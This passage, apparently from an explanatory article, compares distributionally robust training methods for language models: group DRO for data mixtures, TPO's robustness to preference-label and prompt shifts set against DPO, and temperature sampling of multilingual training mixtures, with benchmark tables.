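| IFBench (new instructions) | 21.0% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.1% | 23.0% |
| Mean | 30.5% | 31.9% | 32.1% | 32.9% | 32.9% |

Group DRO improved on the fixed mixture everywhere, so adapting the mixture clearly helped. Removing the worst-case step from the new method barely changed the mean. Five scores fell by at most half a point, and IFEval rose by one point. The last column comes from a single run and the others from three, so differences this small are weak evidence. Most of the improvement over the earlier progress-based method seems to come from handling noise better.

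IFBench is the most relevant benchmark for future tasks, because none of its 58 types of instruction appeared in the training prompts. It is also the only benchmark on which the new method did worse than both group DRO and the progress-based method. Chen and colleagues suggest that the student may adapt less well to unfamiliar instructions, but the differences are again small.

### Three levels of shift in preference data

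Groups of people can differ in the answers they prefer and the questions they ask. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, build an ambiguity set that separately limits how much the mix of groups can shift, how far the numerical representation of a prompt can move, and what share of the preference labels can flip. If 5% of the labels can flip, training aims for 95% confidence in the preferred answer instead of confidence ever closer to 100%.

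They compared this with DPO, the standard method of training on pairs of answers. For a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy in predicting preferences was:

| Training | Shift in groups, average | Shift in groups, worst group | All shifts, average | All shifts, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| Robust to groups only | 83.0% | 76.8% | 82.1% | 76.1% |
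| Robust to prompts only | 82.8% | 80.4% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Robust to labels only | 82.8% | 78.0% | 83.2% | 76.1% |
| Robust to all three | 84.6% | 81.7% | 85.3% | 79.9% |

Even when only the mix of groups changed, reweighting groups raised worst-group accuracy by just 0.6 points, compared with 4.3 for robustness to changes in prompts. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, DPO and group reweighting both had a worst-group accuracy of 83.4% after the same shift. The six groups came from automatic clustering, so they may not match the differences that make preferences hard to predict.

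Jian and Yang also tested larger models on six general benchmarks unrelated to these groups. With the label limit at 0.5%, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model's score for following instructions rose from 75.4% to 79.6%. Its other five scores rose by 0 to 1.2 points. This suggests that robust training need not damage other abilities. However, they did not test group reweighting alone on these benchmarks, so the gain cannot be credited to group DRO.

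### Use in deployed models

It is unclear whether any developer has used worst-case training for a deployed model. The post-training experiments above used open models with at most 9 billion parameters. Panaganti and colleagues work at Tencent, but their experiment used Qwen3 models, not a Tencent product.

Some developers have used simpler rules to set the training mixture. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists eight multilingual models whose developers published the *sampling temperature*, a number T that evens out the mixture. The rule raises each source's original share to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 3.33, the value for the translation and text model mT5, a language with 10% of the text in a two-language corpus would get 34% of the training. Temperature sampling protects small sources without measuring any loss or training a proxy model.

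According to the survey, such rules are the usual starting point when resources are limited, although learned mixtures often perform better. It lists poor transfer between models, datasets and training settings as one of the main obstacles to wider use of learned mixtures, including DoReMi's.
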